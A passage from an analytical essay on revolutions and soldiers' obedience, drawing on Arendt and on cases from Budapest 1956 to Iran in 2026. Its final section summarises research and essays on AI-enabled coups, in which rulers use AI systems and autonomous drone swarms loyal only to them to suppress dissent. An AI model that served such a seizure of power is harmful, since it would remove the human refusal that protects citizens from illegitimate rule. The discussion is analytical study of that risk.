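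Fighters used cheap drones for longer. They adapted camera and farming drones to drop small bombs on outposts, which rebels without aircraft had rarely been able to do. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began a large offensive in northern Myanmar with drones, artillery and thousands of experienced troops. More than 2,000 soldiers surrendered at the town of Laukkai in January 2024, and that August the rebels took Lashio, where the army had a regional headquarters.

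Myanmar's army recovered some of the territory it had lost. It introduced conscription in 2024, bought Chinese drones and jamming equipment, and bombed towns that rebels had captured. China also pressed the ethnic armies along its border to stop fighting. Under that pressure, rebels returned Lashio in April 2025 and the ruby-mining town of Mogok later that year. A neighbour that can cut off rebels' trade and ammunition may hurt them more than the army's weapons do.

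By late 2026 neither side in Myanmar was close to winning. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, now calls himself president, but the resistance holds more than a third of the country, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026). The army still has the largest cities, so it controls a larger share of the population than of the land. DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that in November Kachin rebels took an outpost there and cut a military supply route from Mandalay. On 4 December Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) described an army offensive in the western state of Rakhine that had gained little. DVB and Myanmar Now are Burmese outlets whose licences the army revoked after the coup, so they are not neutral, but a government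 that was winning would be able to point to towns it had captured.

Rebels in Myanmar have used drones to exploit a weak point in the army's supply system. Isolated garrisons depend on helicopters, which have to hover or land at predictable places. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) reports repeated attacks on helicopters at such places in three regions since 2024, using drones that cost a few hundred dollars. The Review has moderate confidence in the pattern but little in the individual claims of damage. If the attacks work, the army will have to abandon outposts, but its jets can still strike. Air strikes in late November killed 49 people and injured more than 90, according to Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026).

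Myanmar's army has also copied the resistance's use of cheap drones. Near the Thai border, it began using first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers into a target through the drone's camera. It did so after heavy infantry losses and Thai complaints about stray shells, according to resistance officials cited in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026). Both sides can buy such drones, but the government can buy more.

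### Syria in late 2024

Syria's government survived more than thirteen years of revolt and then fell in less than two weeks. On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that ruled much of Idlib province, launched an offensive towards Aleppo with its allies. They took Aleppo within three days and Hama on 5 December. Rebels from the south and north entered Damascus on 8 December, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow.

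HTS had used a ceasefire that began in 2020 to put its fighters under one command, train officers and make drones. Its drone unit struck vehicles and command posts as the first lines broke. The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had sent about 150 FPV drones and twenty operators to help, though its Western sources thought this had made only a modest difference.

The condition of the Syrian army mattered more. A career soldier earned around forty dollars a month, and many took bribes at checkpoints to supplement their pay. Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December 2024, when the rebels were already advancing. His allies could offer less help because Russia was occupied in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Russian and Syrian aircraft bombed the rebels, but too few soldiers stayed to fight on the ground. Some resisted strongly outside Hama, while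 others left their uniforms by the road, and at least 2,000 crossed into Iraq.

The army was badly paid and had lost allies before the offensive, so its defeat is not the only evidence that it was already weak. Yet much the same army had obeyed orders through worse fighting in 2012 and 2013. Soldiers probably stopped obeying partly because they no longer expected anyone to rescue them. HTS also promised safety to those who surrendered, so soldiers who expected to lose had less reason to fight to the end. Castro had given Cuban soldiers a similar reason to surrender in 1958 by showing that he would not harm those who did.

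Syria and Myanmar are worth comparing because in both countries the rebels had cheap drones and the government had jets. Assad lost his foreign backers, and his soldiers stopped fighting. Myanmar's generals gained help from China, and enough of their soldiers, including reluctant conscripts, are still holding their positions.

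## Arendt's reply in 1969 and the unarmed revolutions since

Hannah Arendt published *Reflections on Violence* in the New York Review of Books in 1969 and later expanded it into *On Violence*. She wrote that theorists had been saying since the start of the century that revolution became less likely as governments' weapons became more destructive. She thought seventy years of revolutions, successful and unsuccessful, contradicted them. She also explained collapses like that of Assad's government fifty-five years later, when his soldiers walked away while he still had tanks and aircraft.

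Arendt argued that the weapons gap had always been so enormous "that technical improvements make hardly any difference". The government's superiority over a crowd with bottles, petrol bombs and a few guns was absolute, but it lasted only while soldiers and police obeyed commands and were prepared to risk their lives. Once they stopped, their weapons could pass to the rebels. She therefore thought that textbooks on how to make a revolution had the sequence backwards, because people could arm themselves only after the government had begun to disintegrate, and by then they often no longer needed to.

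Arendt's argument depends on her distinction between power and violence. She held that power comes from people acting together, so it requires numbers. Violence requires implements, and a few people can use it against many. But nobody can rule by violence alone, because a ruler needs other people to use the implements. Even slaveholders, who were always outnumbered by their slaves, depended on organised support from one another.

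Chorley had also thought armies decisive, but she found many of the causes of mutiny inside them, such as grievances over service or the politics of officers. Arendt thought obedience depended on opinion and on how many people shared it, so she took a mutiny as a sign that the government had lost support generally. This is the weaker part of her argument, because most Syrian soldiers obeyed for years after much of the country had turned against Assad. Barany's factors, such as an army's unity and how the government treats it, explain that better than public opinion does.

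Arendt did not think a collapse of power always led to revolution. In May 1968, student protests and a general strike brought the French government close to collapse, but nobody was ready to take over. President de Gaulle went to see General Massu, who commanded the French forces in Germany, and came back with the army's support. Arendt thought he had made concessions to get it, including an amnesty for General Salan, one of the leaders of the 1961 revolt in Algiers. She wrote that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

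Arendt also did not think that unarmed people could defeat soldiers who were willing to shoot them. She wrote that "violence can always destroy power", and that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she thought a government that won in this way would lose the support it needed to govern.

Arendt allowed one exception for robot soldiers, which she wrote would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Earlier in the essay she had cited the British engineer Meredith Thring's 1968 forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. Thring was wrong about the date. Arendt kept the exception in her book, and the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes the passage.

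### An illustration in numbers

A simple formula makes Arendt's reasoning explicit. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and she did not use it herself:

usable force = enforcers × share who obey × weapon effectiveness

| | Enforcers | Share who obey | Weapon effectiveness | Usable force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal army, old weapons | 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 9,000 |
| Collapsing army, new weapons | 10,000 | 2% | 10 | 2,000 |

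The second government has less than a quarter of the first government's usable force, even though its weapons are ten times as effective. A government with better weapons also loses more when those weapons change hands. If 3,000 of the men who stopped obeying take their weapons to the rebels, the rebels' force grows by 30,000 on the same scale.

Arendt also went too far, judging by the same numbers. With the new weapons, the government needs only 9 percent of its men to obey to match the loyal army with old weapons. If 20 percent obey, it has 20,000, more than twice what it needs. Better weapons can help a government survive a level of disobedience that would once have ruined it, much as artillery helped Dubasov in Moscow in 1905. Arendt's argument works best if obedience falls almost to nothing once it starts to fail. It often does because, as Trotsky explained, each soldier waits to see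 what the others will do, so a few refusals can lead to many.

The formula does not account for how obedience varies with the order. Men who will guard a ministry may refuse to fire on a crowd outside it. The formula also treats obedience as independent of the weapon, although men may find it easier to kill fellow citizens from far away, as Jane expected of aircrews.

### Budapest in 1956

Arendt's example of weapons changing hands "within a few hours" was the Hungarian revolution. On the evening of 23 October 1956, secret police inside the Budapest radio building fired on a crowd that wanted to broadcast its demands. Hungarian soldiers sent to help the police gave their weapons to the crowd or stood aside, and workers fetched more from factories and depots. Colonel Pál Maléter's superiors sent him with tanks against rebels near the Kilián barracks, but he soon joined the rebels.

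Soviet troops stationed in Hungary entered Budapest before dawn on 24 October 1956. Small groups of rebels attacked their tanks with petrol bombs and guns they had captured, and by the end of the month the Soviet forces had withdrawn from the city. The new prime minister, Imre Nagy, promised a multi-party government and announced that Hungary would leave the Soviet alliance.

On 4 November a much larger Soviet force attacked and crushed most of the resistance within about a week. The fighting since October had killed about 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers. Nagy and Maléter were hanged in 1958.

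The Hungarian rising supports Arendt's account of how a government loses its weapons, but she did not mention that Soviet troops crushed it. Hungarian opinion had little effect on whether those troops obeyed. A government that has lost its own army can therefore survive if an ally sends troops. Communist rulers in Eastern Europe relied on this until the late 1980s, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that his troops would not rescue them.

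### From the countryside back to the city

The Hungarian rebels fought in a capital, where armed revolutions had a poor record. Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) explains how revolutionaries dealt with that problem over the twentieth century. According to Hoopla's description of the book, they moved to the countryside to escape repression and found that peasants could be a revolutionary force. China, Cuba and Vietnam followed this pattern. As cities grew towards the end of the century, revolutionaries returned to them, usually unarmed, and relied on large, visible crowds.

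Unarmed crowds face the same proximity dilemma that armed rebels did, but being close to the government also helps them. Beissinger told Democracy Paradox that a government is also most vulnerable in cities, because its nerve centres are close together. A million people in a capital can stop transport and offices without winning a battle. They can also talk to the soldiers, which guerrillas in the mountains can rarely do.

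In Democracy Paradox's *How are Urban Revolutions Different?* (2022), however, Beissinger says that "only extremely large mobilizations truly tip the odds". A few thousand people in a square are as exposed as a million, and much easier to remove.

Unarmed revolution is close to what Huxley recommended in 1946, since people who cannot win a fight try to win without one. It also makes them depend more on how soldiers behave, because a crowd in a square cannot hide, as guerrillas can, from an army that obeys orders.

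### Tehran, Manila, Leipzig and Beijing

The shah of Iran had about 400,000 soldiers, with American fighter jets and British tanks. On 8 September 1978, his troops fired on a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square that had defied martial law. The opposition said thousands had died. The Iranian journalist Emadeddin Baghi later examined the revolutionary government's records and found 88 deaths in Tehran that day, and 2,781 in the whole revolution.

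The shah hesitated to order killing on a larger scale. Strikes stopped most oil exports, and conscripts began to desert, by some estimates about a thousand a day in early 1979. Most of the army still obeyed when the shah left the country on 16 January. On 9 February, air force technicians at a base in Tehran mutinied, and the Imperial Guard attacked them. Civilians came to help the technicians and took rifles from the base's armoury. Two days later the generals declared the army neutral and sent the troops back to barracks.

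In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines claimed victory in a fraudulent election. Defence minister Juan Ponce Enrile and General Fidel Ramos then rebelled with a few hundred soldiers in two camps in Manila. The Catholic archbishop asked people to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue between the camps. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowd and turned back.

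The next day, their commander on the spot, Colonel Braulio Balbas, received repeated orders to shell the rebel camp. He answered that he was still positioning his guns, and never fired. Helicopter crews sent against the same camp landed inside it and joined the rebels. On television, Marcos told his chief of staff not to attack, although his officers had been ordering attacks for a day. He fled on 25 February. Only a handful of people had died. Balbas's delay is an example of the quiet noncompliance that Tófalvi says researchers find hard to document, and historians know about it mainly because his side lost.

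In East Germany, the decisive confrontation took place in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The government had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and local hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen did not report for duty. About 70,000 people marched, far more than the authorities had expected. Local party leaders asked Berlin for instructions, received no clear answer and pulled their men back, and nobody died. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later and opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November.

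Nobody knows whether the men in Leipzig would have fired, because nobody ordered them to. The case therefore does not disprove the intact-army argument, but it shows that doubts about whether the men will obey, and about the consequences of shooting, can stop leaders from giving the order.

China's leaders gave the order in Beijing four months earlier. They had declared martial law on 20 May 1989 to end weeks of student-led protests. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The columns that did set out were under orders not to shoot, and huge crowds blocked them, gave the soldiers food and argued with them. After a few days the army withdrew to the outskirts.

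The government used the pause to restore obedience among the troops. It replaced Xu, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. It kept the soldiers away from the crowds, gave them political lessons and brought in units from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June the troops returned with orders to clear Tiananmen Square by morning. The 38th Army, under a new commander, did some of the worst shooting. But the 28th Army stalled in the west of the city, where many of its men abandoned their vehicles.

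The Chinese government said that about 300 people died, including soldiers. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of victims' relatives, have identified more than 200 of the dead, and outside estimates range from several hundred to several thousand.

The governments in Manila and Tehran had enough weapons to kill thousands, so differences in weapons do not explain why they fell and Beijing's survived. Neither does conscription, since most Chinese soldiers were conscripts, as most Iranian soldiers had been. China's leaders agreed to use force, and when the first attempt failed they had two weeks to prepare another. Thiers had done much the same in 1871. Marcos and the shah lost control of events before they could rebuild a force that would obey.

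### Tunisia, Egypt and Bahrain in 2011

Protests began in Tunisia in December 2010 after a street vendor set himself on fire. Police did most of the killing. An official commission later counted 338 dead, including prisoners and members of the security forces. Newspapers reported that the army chief, General Rachid Ammar, had refused an order to shoot, but a Tunisian blogger later said he had made the story up, and there is no good evidence that Ammar received such an order. Disobedience by Samir Tarhouni, the head of a police anti-terrorist unit, is better documented. On 14 January 2011 he detained relatives of President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali at the airport without orders. Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that day.

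In Egypt, crowds overwhelmed the police on 28 January and burned many police stations. President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army, but its tanks stood in Cairo's Tahrir Square without firing. On 31 January the generals announced that they would not use force against the people. Defence minister Mohamed Tantawi later testified that nobody had ordered the army to shoot. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and the generals took over. An official inquiry counted at least 846 dead.

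Two and a half years later Egypt's generals overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and his supporters occupied Rabaa Square in Cairo. On 14 August 2013 police cleared the square with the army's support. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead, nearly as many as in the eighteen days of the 2011 uprising. Egypt had a conscript army both times. In 2011 the generals could protect their own position by abandoning Mubarak, while in 2013 the crowd was demanding that they give up power. Many other Egyptians also supported Morsi's removal, which probably made the order easier to obey.

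In Bahrain, protests began on 14 February 2011, and the next day a crowd occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama. Police cleared it on 17 February, killing four people. Soldiers shot at marchers on 18 February, and the crowd then returned to the roundabout. In mid-March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived, mainly to guard important sites, and Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout for good. Bahrain's forces obeyed orders throughout. Most of the protesters were Shia, and the rulers had recruited Sunnis into the forces, many of them from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries. An independent commission appointed by the king counted 35 deaths by mid-April, including five members of the security forces.

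Egypt had roughly seventy times as many people as Bahrain, so the two death tolls work out to about one death per 100,000 people in Egypt and three in Bahrain. In absolute terms, however, Bahrain's government won with very little killing. The protesters did not lose for lack of numbers either. Chenoweth had found earlier that no government survived a campaign with peak participation of at least 3.5 percent of the population, but in 2020 listed Bahrain, with about 6 percent, as one of two exceptions.

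The other uprisings of 2011 are harder to classify. In Libya, two pilots refused to bomb Benghazi and flew to Malta, but the protests there and in Syria turned into civil wars within months.

### Why success has become rarer

Chenoweth and Stephan tried to measure how often unarmed movements win, using a dataset of 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The Weatherhead Center's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes the dataset. Chenoweth and Stephan included campaigns against foreign occupation and for independence as well as attempts to overthrow a government, so their success rates are not exactly success rates for revolutions. They also required at least 1,000 participants, which leaves out protests that police stopped before they reached that size.

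In a second part of that interview, Chenoweth told the Weatherhead Center that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about half the time over the century, but only 33 percent of the time in the most recent eight years. The success rate of violent campaigns had fallen from 27 to 10 percent. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* gives Chenoweth's figures since 2010 as under 34 percent and 8 percent. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth leads, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. This lower success rate does not contradict the other figures, because it covers only movements demanding democracy.

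In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns from 2010 to 2019, up from the previous record of 60 in the decade before. A success rate of one third would give 32 successes in the 2010s, and a rate of one half would give 30 in the 2000s, so the number of successes may have changed much less than the rate.

There is little evidence that new weapons caused the decline in success rates. Peace Science Digest summarises research in which Chenoweth rejects greater brutality as the cause. From 1955 to 2013, governments carried out mass killings against 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 percent of violent ones, and such killings had become less common in the last few years. Smaller-scale shooting had become more common. Security forces used some lethal violence against 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, compared with 80 percent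 from 1900 to 2006. The success rate of armed campaigns fell by a larger proportion than that of unarmed ones, as one would expect if the weapons-gap argument were right, but the decline in both suggests that something besides weapons contributed.

Chenoweth's main explanation is that campaigns have become smaller. At its peak, the average campaign drew about 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Movements also came to rely on marches, which are easier to organise than strikes but put less pressure on a government. Activists can use social media to fill a square in days without creating an organisation that can negotiate or survive arrests, and the police can use it to identify those who took part. More movements had a violent fringe, which gives soldiers a reason to shoot and keeps cautious people at home.

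Rulers also learned from one another's mistakes. After a disputed election in Belarus in 2020, hundreds of thousands marched in Minsk. The police arrested more than 30,000 people over the following months but killed only a few, so there was no massacre that might have split the security forces. President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power with Russian support.

The figures may also reflect which governments were left. If the most fragile dictatorships fell between 1989 and 2011, later movements faced tougher ones, and the success rate would have dropped even if neither side had changed its methods.

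### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

Unarmed or mostly unarmed crowds still overthrew three governments in 2024 and 2025. Students and other young people led the protests in all three countries.

| | Bangladesh, July–August 2024 | Nepal, September 2025 | Madagascar, September–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | Reserved government jobs | A ban on social media, and corruption | Power and water cuts |
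| Who fired | Police, paramilitaries and some soldiers | Police | Police and gendarmes |
| Who did not | The army, at the end | The army, which stayed in barracks until the government had fallen | CAPSAT, an army unit near the capital |
| Dead | Up to 1,400, according to the UN | At least 76, including police and prisoners | At least 22, according to the UN; the government said 12 |
| What followed | The prime minister fled to India | The prime minister resigned, and a former chief justice took over | The president fled, and a colonel from CAPSAT took over |

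In a July 2024 recording verified by the BBC, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh said she had told the security forces to use lethal weapons against protesters wherever they found them. On the night of 4 August, the generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The next day crowds marched on her residence, and she left by helicopter. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence. The UN estimated that far more people were killed in the uprising than in Egypt's in 2011, so a government can kill on a large scale and still fall if its army will not finish suppressing the protests.

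In Nepal, police shot and killed 19 people during protests on 8 September 2025. The shooting brought out angrier crowds, who burned parliament and the main government offices the next day. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned before the army took control of the streets that night.

The overthrow of Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, in October 2025 was close to a coup. On 11 October, officers of CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped put him in power in 2009, told other soldiers not to shoot and escorted protesters into the capital's central square. The unit would probably not have moved against him without the protests, but the protesters did not choose his successor. The case therefore supports the warning by Rasler and colleagues against giving crowds sole credit.

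### Iran in January 2026

On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran closed their shops because the currency had collapsed. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), protests spread to 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces, the largest wave since 1979, and peaked on 8 January 2026. An unnamed European diplomat estimated the crowds at five million people, or more than 5 percent of the population. If that estimate is right, Iran is another exception to Chenoweth's old threshold.

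That day the government cut off the internet and telephones, and its forces began shooting on a much larger scale. Radio Farda's Persian-language report *Iran Human Rights Publishes List of More Than 4,200 Killed* (2026) cites Amnesty International's findings that the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia, the police and plainclothes agents shot from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and upper bodies. Iran's new rulers had created the Guards in 1979 because they did not trust the army they had inherited from the shah.

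The death toll is still in dispute:

- The government announced 3,117 dead. The president's office published a list of 2,986 names, according to AvaToday's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026).
- Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, had documented more than 4,200 names by September. It found that the president's list lacked at least 47 people whom local officials or state media had named.
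- HRANA, a rights group based in the United States, published 7,007 names in February. By its own count, about 6 percent of the deaths it had confirmed by late January were not of protesters.
- The UK government's bulletin mentions estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January, and press reports based on unnamed health officials went above 30,000.

The official figure is almost certainly too low. The two rights groups' counts probably differ partly because their methods differ. In *Documented Figures Far Below Reality of Protester Killings* (2026), Iran Human Rights said it needed at least two independent sources to confirm a death, which the blackout made very difficult. At least 7,000 people were probably killed. The estimates above 12,000 may be right, but no published list of names supports them.

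The timing of the deaths is clearer than the total. Iran Human Rights dated 3,356 of the deaths it recorded to 8 and 9 January, or 91 percent of those with a known date. Baghi counted fewer deaths for the whole revolution of 1978 and 1979. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran* (2026) had reported on 14 January that health ministry sources knew of 3,379 deaths registered between the 8th and the 12th.

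The government needed only rifles and machine guns for this, and the shah had had both. Its enforcers were willing to use them on unarmed people in dozens of cities at once, and no large unit is known to have changed sides. Many of these men had helped crush protests in 2019 and 2022, and unlike the shah's generals, they could not expect leniency from a new government. The speed of the killing probably helped the government too, since it left the crowds little time to win anyone over. The blackout made it harder for protesters, and perhaps for wavering policemen, to find out what was happening elsewhere. On 17 January, internet connections were still at about 2 percent of normal. The UK government's bulletin records only one protest between the 14th and the 28th.

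Students protested again in late February, and a week later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The bombing did not bring down the government. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described the fiercest repression in decades, with forced confessions on television, executions of people detained after the January protests, and threats against the families of Iranians abroad. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets.

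Arendt would not have been surprised that the killing worked at first. She thought terror was the best protection against an insurrection, and that it succeeds by breaking up every organised group until each person is alone. But she expected it eventually to paralyse the country, because a government also needs people to do things for it. By early December 2026 that had not happened, and the government was still in power. But protests had resumed in mid-November, and they included strikes, which soldiers find harder to stop than marches. NCRI's *Truck Drivers' Strike Spreads to More Cities for the Third Consecutive Day* (2026) reported a growing stoppage on 24 November. The NCRI is an exiled opposition coalition that wants the government overthrown, so it may have exaggerated the strike's size.

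## The claim that automated weapons are different

To crush the protests of January 2026, Iran's government needed thousands of men who were willing to shoot. A government with enough autonomous weapons might not need such men. Arendt made an exception for robot soldiers in 1969, and since 2012 several writers have argued that engineers are close to building them.

### From drones to robot armies

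Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) dealt mainly with the danger to civilians in war, but it also warned, in one sentence, that robots could help dictators crack down on their people "without fear their troops would turn on them". The weapons it urged governments to ban did not exist yet, but it cited predictions that they could within 20 to 30 years.

Five months later, in April 2013, Roger Berkowitz applied Arendt's exception to drones in an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center. He called drones "prototypes and even embodiments" of her robot soldiers. But crews on the ground steered the drones of 2013 and decided when to fire, so his description fit only a later weapon that would need no crew. He conceded that people would still have to build, program and maintain such a weapon, but thought programmers and electricians could justify their work far more easily than soldiers could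 justify killing dissenters.

The economist Noah Smith made the argument in terms of cost in a 2014 Quartz article, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. He thought the gun had given ordinary people power, because a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life. Rulers then had to motivate large numbers of armed men. Smith expected this "People Power" to end when robot armies became more cost-effective than infantry, and he thought the resulting tyranny would be "robust to shifts in popular opinion". He knew that existing drones were remote-controlled, but he expected drones that could fight on their own within a couple of decades. His history is too simple, since early guns were neither cheap nor easy to use according to Quigley, but his forecast does not depend on it.

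The most detailed version of this claim is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. The paper is about small groups seizing power, but much of its reasoning also applies to a government facing a revolution. It describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as "a crucial check on power" throughout history, and argues that leaders could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It notes that many researchers and company leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

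The best-known version of this claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits how repressive autocrats can be today. He added that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones might defeat any army and suppress dissent by "following around every citizen". He assumes that what he calls powerful AI, equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would control the drones and plan for the whole swarm.

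A month later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he imagined one person or a small group coordinating 10 million drones, and wanted a public conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". In March, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he contrasted such drones with soldiers, who can question or refuse unlawful commands. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful. But he also told CBS News that today's AI was "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, a statement unlikely to help him sell AI to a military customer.

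### The argument in steps

These writers emphasise different things, but they share an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Revolutions succeed when enforcers stop obeying.
2. Automated weapons do not refuse orders.
3. A ruler can field enough of them to do the enforcers' work.
4. So a mass refusal by soldiers and police will no longer save a revolution.

Automated weapons add a second part, which does not depend on obedience, to the illustrative formula for usable force:

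usable force = (enforcers × share who obey × weapon effectiveness) + (machines × share that work × machine effectiveness)

The numbers are again invented.

| | From enforcers | From machines | Usable force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 enforcers with old weapons, 90% obey | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| All 10,000 defect, no machines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10,000 defect, 500 machines of effectiveness 10, all working | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
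| All 10,000 defect, 500 machines of effectiveness 10, 20% working | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 500 working machines, a government that has lost every soldier still has more than half the force of a loyal army with old weapons. That might be enough against an unarmed crowd. But if 3,000 defectors join the rebels with modern weapons of effectiveness 10, the rebels have a force of 30,000, six times the government's. A few machines alongside a large human army would therefore not protect a ruler if that army changed sides. He would need about 3,000 machines to match the defectors, or an army with far fewer people who could defect.

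Davidson and his co-authors make the opposite point, that even partial automation is dangerous. They note that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other units from intervening. This is true of coups, in which most of the army waits to see who is winning, but it is less reassuring for a ruler whose army has already joined the uprising.

The premise that revolutions succeed when enforcers stop obeying fits Petrograd in 1917 and Tehran in 1979, but not Algeria or the many unarmed campaigns that won without large defections. Automated weapons would not prevent revolutions from succeeding in other ways. A ruler also has to decide to use them. In Leipzig in 1989, machines would have removed the leaders' doubts about whether their men would obey, and perhaps made the order to shoot easier to give, but the leaders would still have faced the consequences of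 a massacre.

### What governments had by 2026

A weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets. Human Rights Watch distinguished three kinds of weapon by the degree of human control. "Human in the loop" weapons fire only on a human command. "On the loop" weapons choose and attack targets while a person watches and can override them. "Out of the loop" weapons choose and attack targets without any human input. The first kind is remotely operated, however much software it contains. The other two are autonomous, although a person who can stop an attack in time is still a safeguard.

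| | Remotely operated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| War | Most armed drones, including the FPV drones of Ukraine and Myanmar | Missile defences, some drones that circle in search of a target, and small numbers of newer drones |
| Internal policing | Police robots and armed drones in a few countries | No confirmed use against a crowd |

James Kingston (2025), writing in UnHerd, cites an estimate that drones caused 70 percent of casualties in Ukraine. Pilots wearing video goggles flew most of them. Enemy jamming can cut a pilot's radio link to the drone, and pilots near the front are themselves targets, so armies have a strong reason to let drones complete an attack without a pilot.

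Kingston reports that Ukraine ordered 10,000 fully autonomous drones in 2024. That was about half a percent of the roughly two million drones Ukraine made that year. Many drones that makers called autonomous at the time automated only the last part of the flight. A pilot chose the target, such as a tank, and software steered the drone into it if the link failed. In January 2026 Amodei described drone warfare in Ukraine as "not fully autonomous yet".

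Missile defence was an early use of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun among existing systems with some autonomy, and notes that their designers limited what they can target, where they operate and for how long. Telling a protester from a bystander is harder than telling an incoming rocket from one. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack people without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had done so.

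Police and governments have used remotely operated weapons within their own countries. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. In 2025, a Haitian government task force, working with a private American security company, flew explosive drones against gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince. The strikes killed hundreds of people, including children, but gangs still held most of the city at the end of the year. The drones let the government kill gang members without sending police into their districts, but it still didn't have enough police to retake those districts.

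Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to spread from war to law enforcement. This forecast is uncertain but reasonable, since police forces have often adopted military equipment.

### The people behind the machines

A drone without a pilot still needs people to make its motors, batteries and chips, to store, charge, arm and repair it, to move it to the right city, and to decide what it should attack. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took about 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, and very few of them were flying it. A small quadcopter needs far less attention, but a swarm of them still needs a depot for storage, charging and repairs.

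If the people who make and service automated weapons refuse to work, their timing matters as much as their numbers. A strike by factory workers on the first day of a revolution doesn't affect the drones already in the warehouse. The people who charge and arm those drones have more influence, because the government needs them that week. A stockpile that lasted a month could outlast many uprisings, but it would be less useful against a year-long campaign of strikes.

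Berkowitz may be right that technicians feel less responsible than soldiers do. Charging a battery is less direct than aiming at a person, and a government can divide the work so that nobody sees all of it. It can also hire foreigners, as Bahrain did for its police. But the Tehran mutiny of February 1979 is evidence against him, because air force technicians began it while the Imperial Guard stayed loyal. Maintenance crews can also rebel, but they are a smaller group than an army, so a ruler can more easily pay them well and watch them closely, as rulers have done with pilots.

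Companies that supply military AI can also refuse some uses of it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI $200 million each, according to *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026). It later demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its AI. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and in late February 2026 it rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from doing business with it.

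Fortune reported on 28 February that OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon almost at once. The following week, protesters put up pictures of robot dogs on the National Mall in Washington to object to the use of OpenAI's technology in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal did not take effect immediately. CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) mentions reports that American forces used the company's AI at the start of the war with Iran, and Amodei had offered to keep providing it until a competitor could take over.

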